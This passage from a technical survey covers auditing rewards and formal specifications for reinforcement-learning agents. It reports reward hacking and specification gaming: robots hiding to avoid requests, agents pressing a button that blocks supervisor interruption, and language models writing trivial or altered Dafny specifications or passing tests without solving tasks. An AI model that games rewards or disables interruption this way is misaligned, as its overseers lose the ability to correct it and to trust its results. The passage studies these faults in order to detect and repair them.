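That experience comes from model checking and doesn't carry over directly to agents that can learn to avoid a trigger. Suppose an office robot is given one of two specifications, G(request → F delivery) or G(spill → F mopped). At the end of each episode, it earns 1 if it satisfied its specification and 0 otherwise.

Suppose people make three requests per episode if they can see the robot, and each delivery succeeds with probability 0.95. A robot that stays in the corridor satisfies the delivery formula with probability $0.95^3 = 0.857$. A robot that hides in a cupboard gets no requests and satisfies it with probability 1, so training favours hiding. Similarly, a robot that spills three cups and mops up each one with probability 0.95 earns 0.857 on average, while one that spills nothing earns 1.

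The two formulas have the same form and the two avoiding robots earn the same reward, but only the robot in the cupboard is exploiting the reward. To tell them apart, the auditor has to ask whether the designer wants the trigger to happen. The designer wants requests, because they are part of the service, but would rather not have spills.

Adding "F request" to the delivery formula only partly fixes the problem. The robot then has to get at least one request, but it can still hide after the first, which earns 0.95 instead of 0.857. Safer fixes are to send requests by a route the robot can't block or to reward each completed delivery.

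A faulty detector can also make a clause vacuous. If the labelling function never reports a request, the reward machine treats every run as a success, even when people have requested coffee and not received it. An auditor should compare the reported number of triggers with an independent count.

### Measuring how often a clause mattered

Bacchiani's *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* turns the model-checking test into an audit of trained policies. Its main example uses FrozenLake, a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani adds an optional activation square and a reset square, with the specification

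$$\text{F goal} \;\land\; \text{G not hole} \;\land\; \text{G}(\text{act} \to \text{F reset}).$$

An agent that steps on the activation square must later visit the reset square. To find out whether the reset mattered in a successful run, the auditor replaces "reset" with "false" in the formula, which turns the last clause into "G not act". A run that avoided the activation square still satisfies the altered formula, so it didn't need the reset, while a run that visited both squares no longer does, so it needed the reset.

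The audit then calculates three numbers for a policy $\pi$ and a part $\psi$ of the formula.

**Vacuity score.** This is the share of successful runs in which $\psi$ made no difference:

$$V_\psi(\pi) = 1 - P(\psi \text{ was needed} \mid \text{the run satisfied the formula}).$$

If 80 of 100 runs succeed and 20 of those needed the reset, the score is $1 - 20/80 = 0.75$. The score is undefined if no run succeeds.

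The **environmental floor** is the lowest vacuity score of any policy that satisfies the formula with at least a chosen probability. Suppose a visitor comes in 30% of episodes and makes a request if the robot is in sight. A robot that is always in sight and always delivers has a vacuity score of 0.7. No policy can score lower, so the floor is also 0.7, and the robot's excess over it is 0, which means it isn't avoiding requests. A robot that hides has a score of 1 and an excess of 0.3.

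**Matched-reference excess** is how far a policy's vacuity score exceeds the average score of other trained policies that do about equally well. These are policies whose satisfaction probability is within 0.02 of its own and whose task return differs from its own by at most 5% of the range of returns. A training method that tends to produce a positive excess leads agents to avoid the clause more often than comparable methods do.

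### What the audit found

Bacchiani trained 50 FrozenLake agents with each of three rewards: the ordinary task reward, a sparse reward, and a shaped reward. The sparse reward came only at the end of a run that satisfied the formula. The shaped reward added a potential based on how close the agent was to satisfying the formula. The environmental floor was 0 because an equally good route used both special squares.

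| Training reward | Average excess vacuity | 95% interval | Policies that avoided the reset clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

The paper reports that 44 of the sparse-reward agents had a positive excess. The other two counts follow from the averages, assuming that each policy takes a single fixed route and so scores either 0 or 1. (One task-only agent never satisfied the formula, so it has no score.)

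By the shaping theorem, the sparse and shaped rewards have the same optimal policies, yet agents trained on the sparse reward avoided the clause almost twice as often. This difference depends on which of several equally good policies the learning algorithm happens to find, so studying the optimal policies would not have predicted it. Bacchiani also reran the experiment with larger and smaller rewards, another learning algorithm and different training settings to check that the result didn't depend on one setup.

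Avoiding the activation square isn't an exploit here, since both routes take eight moves and earn the same return. But the successful runs provide no evidence about what the 44 agents would do after stepping on it. Bacchiani recommends preferring policies that exercise the clause and adding tests that force the trigger. In FrozenLake, such tests could start some runs on the activation square.

In Taxi, an agent must pick up a passenger and drop them off within 22 steps. If it enters a maintenance-warning situation, it must later visit a maintenance location. All 15 trained agents (five for each reward) avoided the warning, so none of the successful runs tested the maintenance clause. Bacchiani concludes that the training method deserves no credit for satisfying the clause. But the agents' shared behavior doesn't prove that the environment forced them to avoid the warning. An auditor would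 need the environmental floor to establish that.

Like the traffic light, two versions of the office task show vacuity that is harmless and needs no repair. In one, every agent found a clear route around the decorations, so it could obey the rule against breaking them without giving anything up. In the other, the agent could collect coffee and mail in either order. Each agent used only one order, so each half of the "either/or" was vacuous in about half of the policies. The choice of reward made no clear difference.

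In Safe Interruptibility, the agent has to reach a goal without pressing a button that stops a supervisor from interrupting it. Pressing the button increases the task reward. With the task reward alone, 47 of 50 agents pressed it and never satisfied the specification. With either reward based on the formula, none of the 50 agents pressed it.

Those agents satisfied the formula only half the time, but this was the highest probability available. The formula requires the agent to reach the goal, so a run in which the supervisor stops the agent counts as a failure. An agent that found a way to prevent interruption without the button would therefore score higher. Replacing "F goal" with "F(goal or interrupted)" would remove that incentive, but the designer would then have to make sure that the agent couldn't interrupt itself to avoid the task.

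The vacuity score adds nothing in this case because the satisfaction probability already shows the problem. Bacchiani advises resolving the conflict between the task reward and the specification before comparing how policies satisfy it.

Sometimes an agent never learns to satisfy the formula. In one published grid task, agents had to visit colours in order while avoiding bombs. All 28 agents trained on the shaped reward succeeded, but none of the 28 trained on the task reward or the 28 trained on the sparse reward did. In a larger grid with a moving enemy, all 11 agents trained on the shaped reward succeeded, and again none trained on the other two rewards did, with 11 agents for each. Checks with up to one million episodes for the task reward and two million for the sparse reward didn't change the result. An auditor who saw only the failures might have wrongly concluded that the specification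 was impossible to satisfy.

### Why removing a clause and retraining proves little

Bacchiani proves that weakening or removing a clause, training again and comparing the policies often can't show whether the clause influenced training. Let $S$ be the original formula and $W$ the weaker one, so every run that satisfies $S$ also satisfies $W$. Each training reward is 1 at the end of a run that satisfies its formula and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is the probability of satisfying the formula.

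1. Suppose some policy satisfies $S$ with probability 1. Its return under the reward for $S$ is 1, and no policy can do better.
2. All of its successful runs also satisfy $W$, so its return under the reward for $W$ is 1 as well.
3. The same policy is therefore optimal under both rewards, and training on either can produce it.

The shaped reward has the same optimal policies, so the argument covers it too.

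In FrozenLake, removing the reset clause leaves "reach the goal and avoid the holes", and both original routes are still optimal. If more agents used the activation square after retraining, the cause might be the missing clause or how the algorithm chose between equally good routes. Finding no difference would also be inconclusive, since the two rewards share optimal policies and the same learner may settle on one of those each time. The theorem doesn't apply if no policy satisfies the full formula with certainty, because removing the clause can then change which policies are optimal.

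To show that training can have a measurable effect, Bacchiani compared two objectives with no optimal policy in common. One required the agent to visit the activation square and the other forbade it. All 50 agents in each group learned their objective, and a statistical measure of the difference between the groups' behaviour was 0.618, against a threshold of 0.026 for differences between training runs alone. The comparison can therefore detect an effect, but two groups that learn opposite instructions are bound to behave differently, and the result doesn't measure the influence of the original reset clause.

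Bacchiani also checked how often published specifications allow a clean weakening test. The sample contained 173 specifications, 149 from DeepLTL and 24 from work on reward machines, with 4,526 occurrences of clauses and smaller parts. Only 631, or 14%, passed the first screen, which looks only at the formulas. There were two main reasons for failure, and some occurrences had both:

- For 3,482 occurrences, weakening one part gave the same formula as weakening another. For example, replacing "office" with "true" in "F office" gives "true", and so does replacing the whole formula. An experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.
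- Another flag applied to 1,297 occurrences that the formula can't do without, such as "office" in "F office". Every successful run needs these, so finding that they mattered is no surprise.

In the three DeepLTL files, no occurrence passed every check. Bacchiani trained no agents on these specifications, so the figures don't measure how often agents satisfy them vacuously. But they show why an auditor should check that the comparison makes sense before deleting a clause and retraining.

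The audit's main limitation is that its environments are all small enough for a computer to list every state and calculate exact optimal policies, satisfaction probabilities and floors. FrozenLake is also the only environment in which equally good policies differed in vacuity according to how Bacchiani trained them. In a larger environment, an auditor can still estimate the vacuity score from recorded runs. If 300 independent successful runs never needed a clause, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true score is at least 0.99. The floor is harder to estimate because it depends on policies that nobody has trained. Comparing 50 training runs per method would also be too expensive for most large models.

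### Trivial specifications as a source of reward

A related fault affects language models that earn reward for writing programs or specifications that pass a formal verifier. As with vacuity, a specification can hold without ruling out the behaviour that the designer wanted to prevent. These rewards don't depend on history, because the verifier checks only the finished program. Some of the systems below let the model try several times and keep a record of its attempts, but the fault doesn't depend on that record.

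Several of these systems use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A "requires" clause states what must be true of a program's input, and an "ensures" clause states what the program guarantees about its output. As *VerusEval* (2026) explains for a similar language, any program passes if the input condition is always false or the output condition is always true. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example in a third language, using a program that swaps the case of a letter. The verifier accepted an inadequate specification written by a language model, just as it accepts "ensures true". An existing measure of how much a specification rules out gave the inadequate specification 0.36, "ensures true" 0.09 and an exact specification 0.94, so it can show differences that the verifier's verdict does not.

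*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write specifications for existing programs. The reward is 0.05 for readable code, 0.15 more if it compiles, 0.30 more if it verifies, and up to 0.50 more for the share of deliberately wrong outputs that the specification rejects. One program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. One of the wrong outputs used to test its specification is 100 for the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. The rewards for several specifications, calculated from the published formula, are as follows.

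| Specification | Verifies? | Wrong outputs rejected | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ensures true", if the safeguard is off | Yes | 0 of 4 | 0.50 |
| The result is at least −1 | Yes | 0 of 4 | 0.50 |
| For non-empty lists, the result is at least as large as every element | Yes | 1 of 4 | 0.625 |
| As above, and the result is in the list | Yes | 3 of 4 | 0.875 |
| A complete specification whose proof fails | No | Not tested | 0.20 |

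An empty specification would therefore earn more than a serious attempt that fails to verify. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues give zero reward if the model writes trivial clauses such as "ensures true" and "requires false", changes the program, or adds an "assume" statement, which tells the verifier to accept something without proof. The table's second row shows a possible gap. The clause "the result is at least −1" barely constrains the program, but a filter that looks only for literally empty clauses would miss it, and a specification this weak would still earn more than the failed proof.

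Huang and colleagues removed parts of the reward to see what each did. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing the wrong-output tests reduced the average share of wrong outputs rejected from 22.2% to 19.1%. When they removed the verification reward instead, the share rose to 29.4%, but the model produced fewer verifiable specifications than before reinforcement learning. Without verification, a model can reject wrong outputs by writing conditions so strict that the correct program fails them too.

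An auditor can test a temporal-logic formula the same way, by writing down some bad runs and counting how many the formula rejects. G(request → F delivery) rejects a run in which the robot ignores a request, but accepts one in which the robot hides in the cupboard and never receives a request.

A verifier can also accept most programs while proving little about them. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing system that writes Dafny programs and translates them into Python. On the HumanEval coding benchmark, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any "ensures" clause, which states a condition on the output. Only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the separate specification, though a clause can be meaningful without doing so. The example in the system's prompt had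 no output condition, so the model was following its instructions. The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show what models would learn from being trained on a pass rate.

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, found the fault while training a model to write programs that satisfied fixed specifications. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but some of the solutions in a sample Tan inspected were trivial. One task required only that the result be at least 0, so the model returned 0. Another specification included a helper function that calculated the answer, and the model just called it. Tan regularly logged outputs for only five held-out tasks, so the inspection doesn't show how much of the increase came from such shortcuts.

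Tan then used another language model to rate 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful and hard enough. On this set, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The filtered tasks were harder and came from more sources, so the lower scores aren't due only to the loss of shortcuts. A later run with a larger model, which was given the verifier's error messages and could try again, raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%.

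In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prevent the model from making its own task easier. Before the episode starts, they count what the model has to prove, so adding a trivial statement such as "true" to a proof earns nothing. A separate check overrides the verifier if the model has changed the specification or assumed what it was supposed to prove.

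| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof that passes only because the model changed the specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

With this reward, a 35-billion-parameter model went from solving 66.1% to 93.5% of held-out code-writing tasks in DafnyBench. A pass-or-fail reward with the same protection against cheating reached 71.0%, so the difference comes mainly from giving credit for partial proofs. Neither reward corrects a specification that is too weak. If the task requires only a result of at least 0, a program that always returns 0 still earns the full score of 3.

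## Running the audit: tools, cost and repairs

An audit goes fastest when each check uses what the previous one produced. If the list of reward memory is missing an item, for example, every later calculation describes the wrong system. A workable order follows.

1. Write the designer's aim as a number that code can compute from a finished run, such as cups actually delivered. The reviewer should end up with a logging function that shares no detectors or stored values with the reward.
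2. List the reward memory and test for memory that nobody declared. This gives one row per item, with its starting value, update rule, resets, and everyone who can read or write it.
3. Build the product process and search it for loops. The reviewer should have each loop's discounted value and a decision, from somebody who knows the aim, on whether it should earn reward.
4. Compare the returns of scripted pairs of runs, such as an answer with and without filler. The pairs become a test file to rerun whenever anyone changes the reward.
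5. Work out what the next success is worth at every value of each counter. This gives a table of jumps and a set of starting points on either side of them.
6. Measure the detectors and try to change the stored values. The reviewer should have error rates, the cost of a single error, and a list of the values that the agent can alter.
7. If the reward came from a formula, check the translation. The result is the range of settings for which the best policy under the reward is also best under the formula.
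8. Train an agent on the reward. The reviewer should have the trained policy and separate logs of its reward and the designer's measure.
9. Repeat the detector tests on that policy's runs, and count how often each clause of the specification mattered.

After any repair, the auditor goes back to step 2, because many repairs add memory of their own.

### What the software does

Existing software can do most of the calculations in steps 3, 5 and 7. A probabilistic model checker takes a description of a decision process, lists every state the process can reach, and computes the highest or lowest value that any policy can achieve for a chosen quantity. PRISM and Storm are two free ones. In PRISM's language, the robot that clears solar panels looks like this:

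```
mdp
module robot
  last : [0..2] init 0;  // 0 = none, 1 = large, 2 = small
  [large] true -> (last'=1);
  [small] true -> (last'=2);
endmodule
rewards "pay"
  [large] last!=1 : 2;
  [small] last!=2 : 1;
endrewards
rewards "aim"
  [large] true : 2;
  [small] true : 1;
endrewards
```

The variable `last` is the reward memory. The world is the same every morning, so the model needs no other variable. "Pay" is the specified reward and "aim" is the electricity that the designer wants. The auditor's query is

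```
R{"pay"}max=? [ C{discount=0.9} ]
```

which means the highest expected total of "pay", with a discount factor of 0.9. The answer is 15.26, and the same query for "aim" gives 20. The auditor then fixes the robot's choices to the policy that maximises "pay" and evaluates "aim" for that policy, which gives 15.26. This matches the loss of 4.74 calculated by hand earlier.

PRISM 4.11, released in October 2026, introduced discounted queries of this kind. According to PRISM's *Reward-based properties*, accumulated rewards can't be negative, so a reward with penalties needs a constant $b$ added to every step. Over an endless run, this raises every policy's return by the same $b/(1-\gamma)$. But if the constant stops when the episode ends, policies with longer episodes gain more from it and the ranking can change, so the auditor should keep adding it after the task is over.

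Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, apply the same method to a children's game in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The policy that is best for winning collects all the cherries in time with probability 0.77, while a policy optimised for cherries does so with probability 0.91. Three other features of Storm are useful for an audit:

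- When several policies tie for the highest reward, the software returns only one, and another may be much worse for the designer. Storm can combine objectives in a single query, for example by finding the longest expected game among policies that win at least 60% of the time. An auditor could similarly look for the lowest "aim" among policies that earn nearly the highest "pay".
- Storm accepts ranges in place of exact probabilities. When Volk and colleagues let each probability of the die vary by 1/36, the best chance of winning ranged from 0.43 to 0.80. Detector error rates are often just as uncertain.
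- The user sets the numerical tolerance. Loosening it to 0.1 changed the computed chance of winning from 0.631 to 0.582, so a loose setting could hide a small exploit.

For long-run averages, Storm's *Properties* lists a separate operator that also works when the agent has choices to make.

Copying a reward into PRISM's language by hand creates a second version that may differ from the training code. Stormvogel, a Python library for Storm, avoids this by building the model from ordinary Python functions. The user must define when two states count as equal, and if that definition leaves out an item of reward memory, the library merges states that earn different rewards. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) introduced the UMB file format, which can be used to move the finished model between PRISM, Storm and other checkers. The format can store each variable's value in each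 state, so the auditor can still tell a change in the world from a change in the record.

For rewards based on logic, Spot and Owl translate LTL formulas into automata. Mungojerrie passes a formula to one of these translators, trains an agent with a chosen reward scheme, and then computes the exact probability that the learned policy satisfies the formula. Hahn and colleagues demonstrate Mungojerrie with a gambler who starts with 5 units, wants to reach 7, and must quit if her wealth falls to 1 more than once. The learned policy succeeds with probability 5/7, the highest possible, and never lets her wealth fall to 1. Even a provably optimal policy can therefore satisfy a clause, here the quitting rule, without ever triggering it.

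### What exact checking costs

A 10,000-state environment with three counters that each run from 0 to 9 has $10{,}000 \times 10^3 = 10$ million combined states. If each state has four actions with two possible outcomes each, there are 80 million transitions, which take up about 1 GB at 12 bytes each.

Most checkers solve such models by value iteration, which starts with a guess for every state and improves all the guesses in repeated sweeps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, shrinking the initial error by a factor of a million takes about 1,400 sweeps, or $1.1 \times 10^{11}$ small calculations. A computer that does a billion per second needs about two minutes. At $\gamma = 0.999$, it needs about 18 minutes. This increase is consistent with *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013), which shows that the number of sweeps can grow slightly faster than $1/(1-\gamma)$.

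Each additional counter multiplies the size by ten, so six counters would need about 1 TB. Checking the reward machine without the environment needs far less computing, because three counters have only 1,000 combined values, and this check is enough to rule out many loops. Merging states that behave identically can also reduce the size, and in the fruit game it removed 95% of about 22,500 states.

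Linear programming gives exact answers in polynomial time, but it often performs worse than other methods on models with more than a few thousand states, according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024). The same paper notes that until about a decade ago, popular model checkers ran value iteration without a sound stopping rule. *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) notes that the popular algorithms for undiscounted questions generally take exponential time in the worst case.

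Formulas can require more computation than counters. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) gives the checking time as polynomial in the size of the model but doubly exponential in the size of the formula. A function such as $2^{2^n}$ reaches 65,536 at $n = 4$ and 4.3 billion at $n = 5$. That is a worst case, but the coffee formula needs only three automaton states. The auditor can run the translator and count the states before planning anything else.

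A machine with two unlimited counters that can test whether each is zero can imitate any computer program, so finding out whether it ever reaches a rewarded state is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves in every case. A cap on the counters or a fixed episode length makes the model finite again. If the rewards are bounded and discounted, the auditor can also stop the calculation once later rewards are too small to matter, and accept an approximate answer.

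Hiding the memory from the agent makes exact checking harder too. Volk and colleagues note that checking partly hidden processes is undecidable in general, so Storm computes upper and lower bounds instead. In the fruit game, the two bounds were equal. Hiding the trees did not reduce the players' best chance of winning, because they could count the fruit as they picked it. When somebody stole fruit at random before the game began, the players could no longer work out the count, and their best chance of winning was 0.660 with the trees hidden, compared with 0.666 with them visible.

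### When the system is too large to check exactly

For a language model, or an environment that is itself a neural network, nobody can list the states. The fallback is to train an agent on the reward and see what it does, while logging the designer's own measure but never using it in training.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small example of this, designed so that the right answer is known. A robot has 40 steps on a 5 by 5 grid with four units of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. A simple sensor sets the reward by counting the squares that don't look dirty, up to 24, while the designer's measure counts only dirt delivered to the bin.

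Osei first ran two scripted policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and delivered nothing, while the honest policy averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units. This test needs no training, and it shows that sensor scores don't distinguish the two policies. Osei then trained two agents on a single layout.

| Agent | Final sensor score | Units delivered | Units covered |
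|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reward only | 23 | 0 of 4 | 2 |
| Sensor reward with a penalty for hiding dirt | 23 | 2 of 4 | 0 |

An auditor who saw only the sensor scores would have found no difference between these agents. (The figures for the first agent disagree by one unit, because a score of 23 means that three units disappeared from view, while Osei's accounting lists two.)

The penalty applies to each unit that the robot covers and to any unit that it is still carrying at the end. Each unit that disappears from view ends up covered, carried or delivered, so

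$$\text{gain in sensor score} = \text{units delivered} + \text{units penalised}.$$

If the code stopped every run before it exceeded $K$ penalised units, deliveries could never be more than $K$ below the sensor gain. Osei's experiment used an ordinary penalty instead of this hard limit, and the second agent still finished holding one undelivered unit.

Apart from the penalty, the agents also differed in their training. The second trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the first agent's level. The designer has to know the exploit before writing a penalty like this, so the experiment supports the method more as a way to fix known exploits than to discover new ones.

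Osei's agents could always see whether they were carrying dirt. To find out what reward memory contributes, an auditor should train one agent that sees the memory and another that doesn't, with everything else equal. If the agent is a language model, hiding the memory includes clearing files and notes from earlier attempts. The auditor also needs a third policy for comparison. The solar robot's highest-reward policies with and without the record both produce about 15.2 units of electricity, so comparing only these two would suggest that the memory does no harm. A policy that aims directly for electricity produces 20, which reveals the loss. If the auditor can't train such a policy, they can script an honest one instead.

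Finding no exploit is little evidence that none exists if the training was too weak to find one. The auditor can test this by planting a known exploit and checking whether the agent finds it. To measure how often coding agents cheat, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) similarly builds exploits into its tasks so that software can flag their use automatically.

An audit should try searches that need less compute before a full training run. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) introduced realistic faults into programs that check mathematics, code and structured output. Direct search, small-scale reinforcement learning and a limited number of trial submissions all exploited these faults to produce answers that scored highly but were mostly wrong. The paper recommends comparing a permissive version of the checker with a stricter one and inspecting the cases where their results differ.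 For a reward machine, the two versions might differ in what counts as "coffee delivered" or in what clears the record.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) shows how little such a search can cost. One attempt per task to pass the tests without solving the problem succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 in DeepSWE and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. The paper's checks on another set of programming tasks, SWE-bench, cost \$14.36 in model calls. These tests grade finished work, whereas an exploit that depends on a counter may need a long run before it increases the reward, so the same budget would cover fewer attempts.

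### Reward machines written by models

Language models can now write reward machines from plain instructions. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) used Gemma-4-31B to write them for 12 tasks in a grid world, a robot-arm simulator and a 3D room. The same model also served as the labelling function, because it is a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images.

In 114 of 120 attempts, the machine the model wrote accepted the same event sequences as an expert's. The other six machines were malformed, for example because one event led to two different next states, and software can detect that kind of error without knowing the task. All 120 attempts succeeded when the researchers supplied the list of events and had the model write a small machine for each part of a task. When the model wrote the whole machine at once, it failed in all ten attempts at each of three robot-arm tasks,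 where the robot could do the steps in more than one valid order.

These results are more informative about writing machines than about checking them. The comparison requires an expert's machine for the same task, which is the work that automation was supposed to save. It checks only whether sequences of up to 15 events lead to success, so it could miss a wrong intermediate reward. When the model had also invented the event names, the same model translated them into the expert's names for the comparison. The agents in the main experiments trained with the experts' machines, so their success rates don't show what happens when an agent optimises a machine that a model wrote.

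Reading the images caused more trouble than writing the machines.

| Event in the robot-arm simulator | Labels that were correct |
|---|---|
| Cube is in the drawer | 99.3% |
| Drawer is unlocked | 98.3% |
| Window is unlocked | 97.0% |
| Drawer is open | 74.6% |
| Window is fully open | 59.0% |

The window was fully open in 36.1% of the images, so labeling every image "not fully open" would have been correct 63.9% of the time, more often than the model was. Agents succeeded at closing and locking both the drawer and the window 53% of the time with the model's labels and 97% of the time with true labels.

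Keeping a probability for each machine state didn't help by itself. In the task of opening the drawer and window, agents succeeded 59% of the time when the machine treated every label as correct, and 49% when it kept probabilities instead. Success rose to 98% only when the method also used facts such as "a locked drawer can't open". Somebody still has to supply true labels for some runs, because the method needs each detector's error rates. The update also treats every image as new evidence, so it could repeat the double counting that misled the mining robot. The robot-arm agents learned from a fixed set of recordings and couldn't seek out images that the model mislabels, so an auditor should repeat the test with an agent that can.

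### Proving a conflict before the agent runs

For coding tasks, formal checking can find some faults before any agent starts work. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for tasks whose description and tests contradict each other. A coding agent can pass such tests only by departing from what the description requires.

One language-model agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour in Lean, a language with a built-in proof checker. A second agent translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two. Lean then checks a proof that no program can both behave as intended and pass the tests. Anyone can recheck the proof without trusting the models, but they have to trust that the two translations are faithful.

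Biyani and Dvijotham planted contradictions in the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks. SpecGuard certified up to 51.1% of them with a proof (using GPT-5.6 Sol). It detected up to 72.8% (using Claude Fable 5) when weaker evidence from running the specification also counted. The next table compares SpecGuard with a panel of five language-model judgments, using GPT-5.6 Sol for both.

| | SpecGuard | Model as judge |
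|---|---|---|
| Contradictions detected | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Contradictions wrongly cleared | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarms on sound tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Cost per task | \$0.26 | \$0.84 |

SpecGuard didn't detect more contradictions than the judge. Its advantages are that most of its detections come with a proof and that it usually reports unclear cases as unclear. A manual review of 60 proofs found 52 faithful to the task, 2 weak and 6 spurious. Of 22 contradictions that arose naturally in public software projects, SpecGuard detected 9 (8 with proofs), wrongly cleared 1 and was inconclusive on 12.

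SpecGuard doesn't yet extend to rewards with memory. It handles behaviour that can be written as a relation between input and output values. One update of a reward machine fits that description, because it takes a machine state and some events and gives a new state and a reward. But a return doesn't fit, because it depends on a whole run and on how the environment responds to the agent.

The other reason is that an exploitable reward is usually still compatible with the aim. In the coffee task with a pickup bonus, a robot can deliver the coffee and collect reward for it, but another policy earns more. To rule out an exploit, an auditor would need to prove that no policy earns more while serving the aim less well, which for now requires a model checker and a model small enough to solve.

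### Matching repairs to findings

| Finding | Repair |
|---|---|
| Memory that nobody declared | Remove it from the reward, or add it to the product process and repeat the checks |
| Memory that carries over between episodes | Reset it each episode, or analyse all of training as one process |
| A loop that earns reward without serving the aim | Pay for changes in a potential, and set the final potential to zero |
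| A pay-once flag that the agent can reset | Block the reset, or keep the flag outside its reach |
| Filler steps that raise the total | Clip the step scores, then pay for differences between them |
| A higher total for spoiling the first attempt | Credit the first attempt only with its own score |
| A higher total for undoing finished work | Compare each action with doing nothing from that step on |
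| A streak bonus or quota that distorts choices | Pay the same amount for every success |
| One false event that keeps earning reward | Pay once, after a second, independent detector confirms the event |
| An estimate that rises with repeated readings | Count repeated readings of the same situation once |
| A stored value that the agent can change | Move the value and its log to a system that the agent can't write to |
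| Feedback that the agent can steer | Learn the reward from what a fixed default policy would have observed |
| A translated reward that favours a risky shortcut | Set a deadline and remove discounting |
| A clause that successful runs never tested | Start test runs at the trigger, and send triggers by a route that the agent can't block |
| A specification that accepts bad runs | Add those runs to a test set and tighten the formula until it rejects them |
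| A faulty machine written by a model | Have the model write it in parts, reject malformed machines, and test it on runs that a person has labelled |
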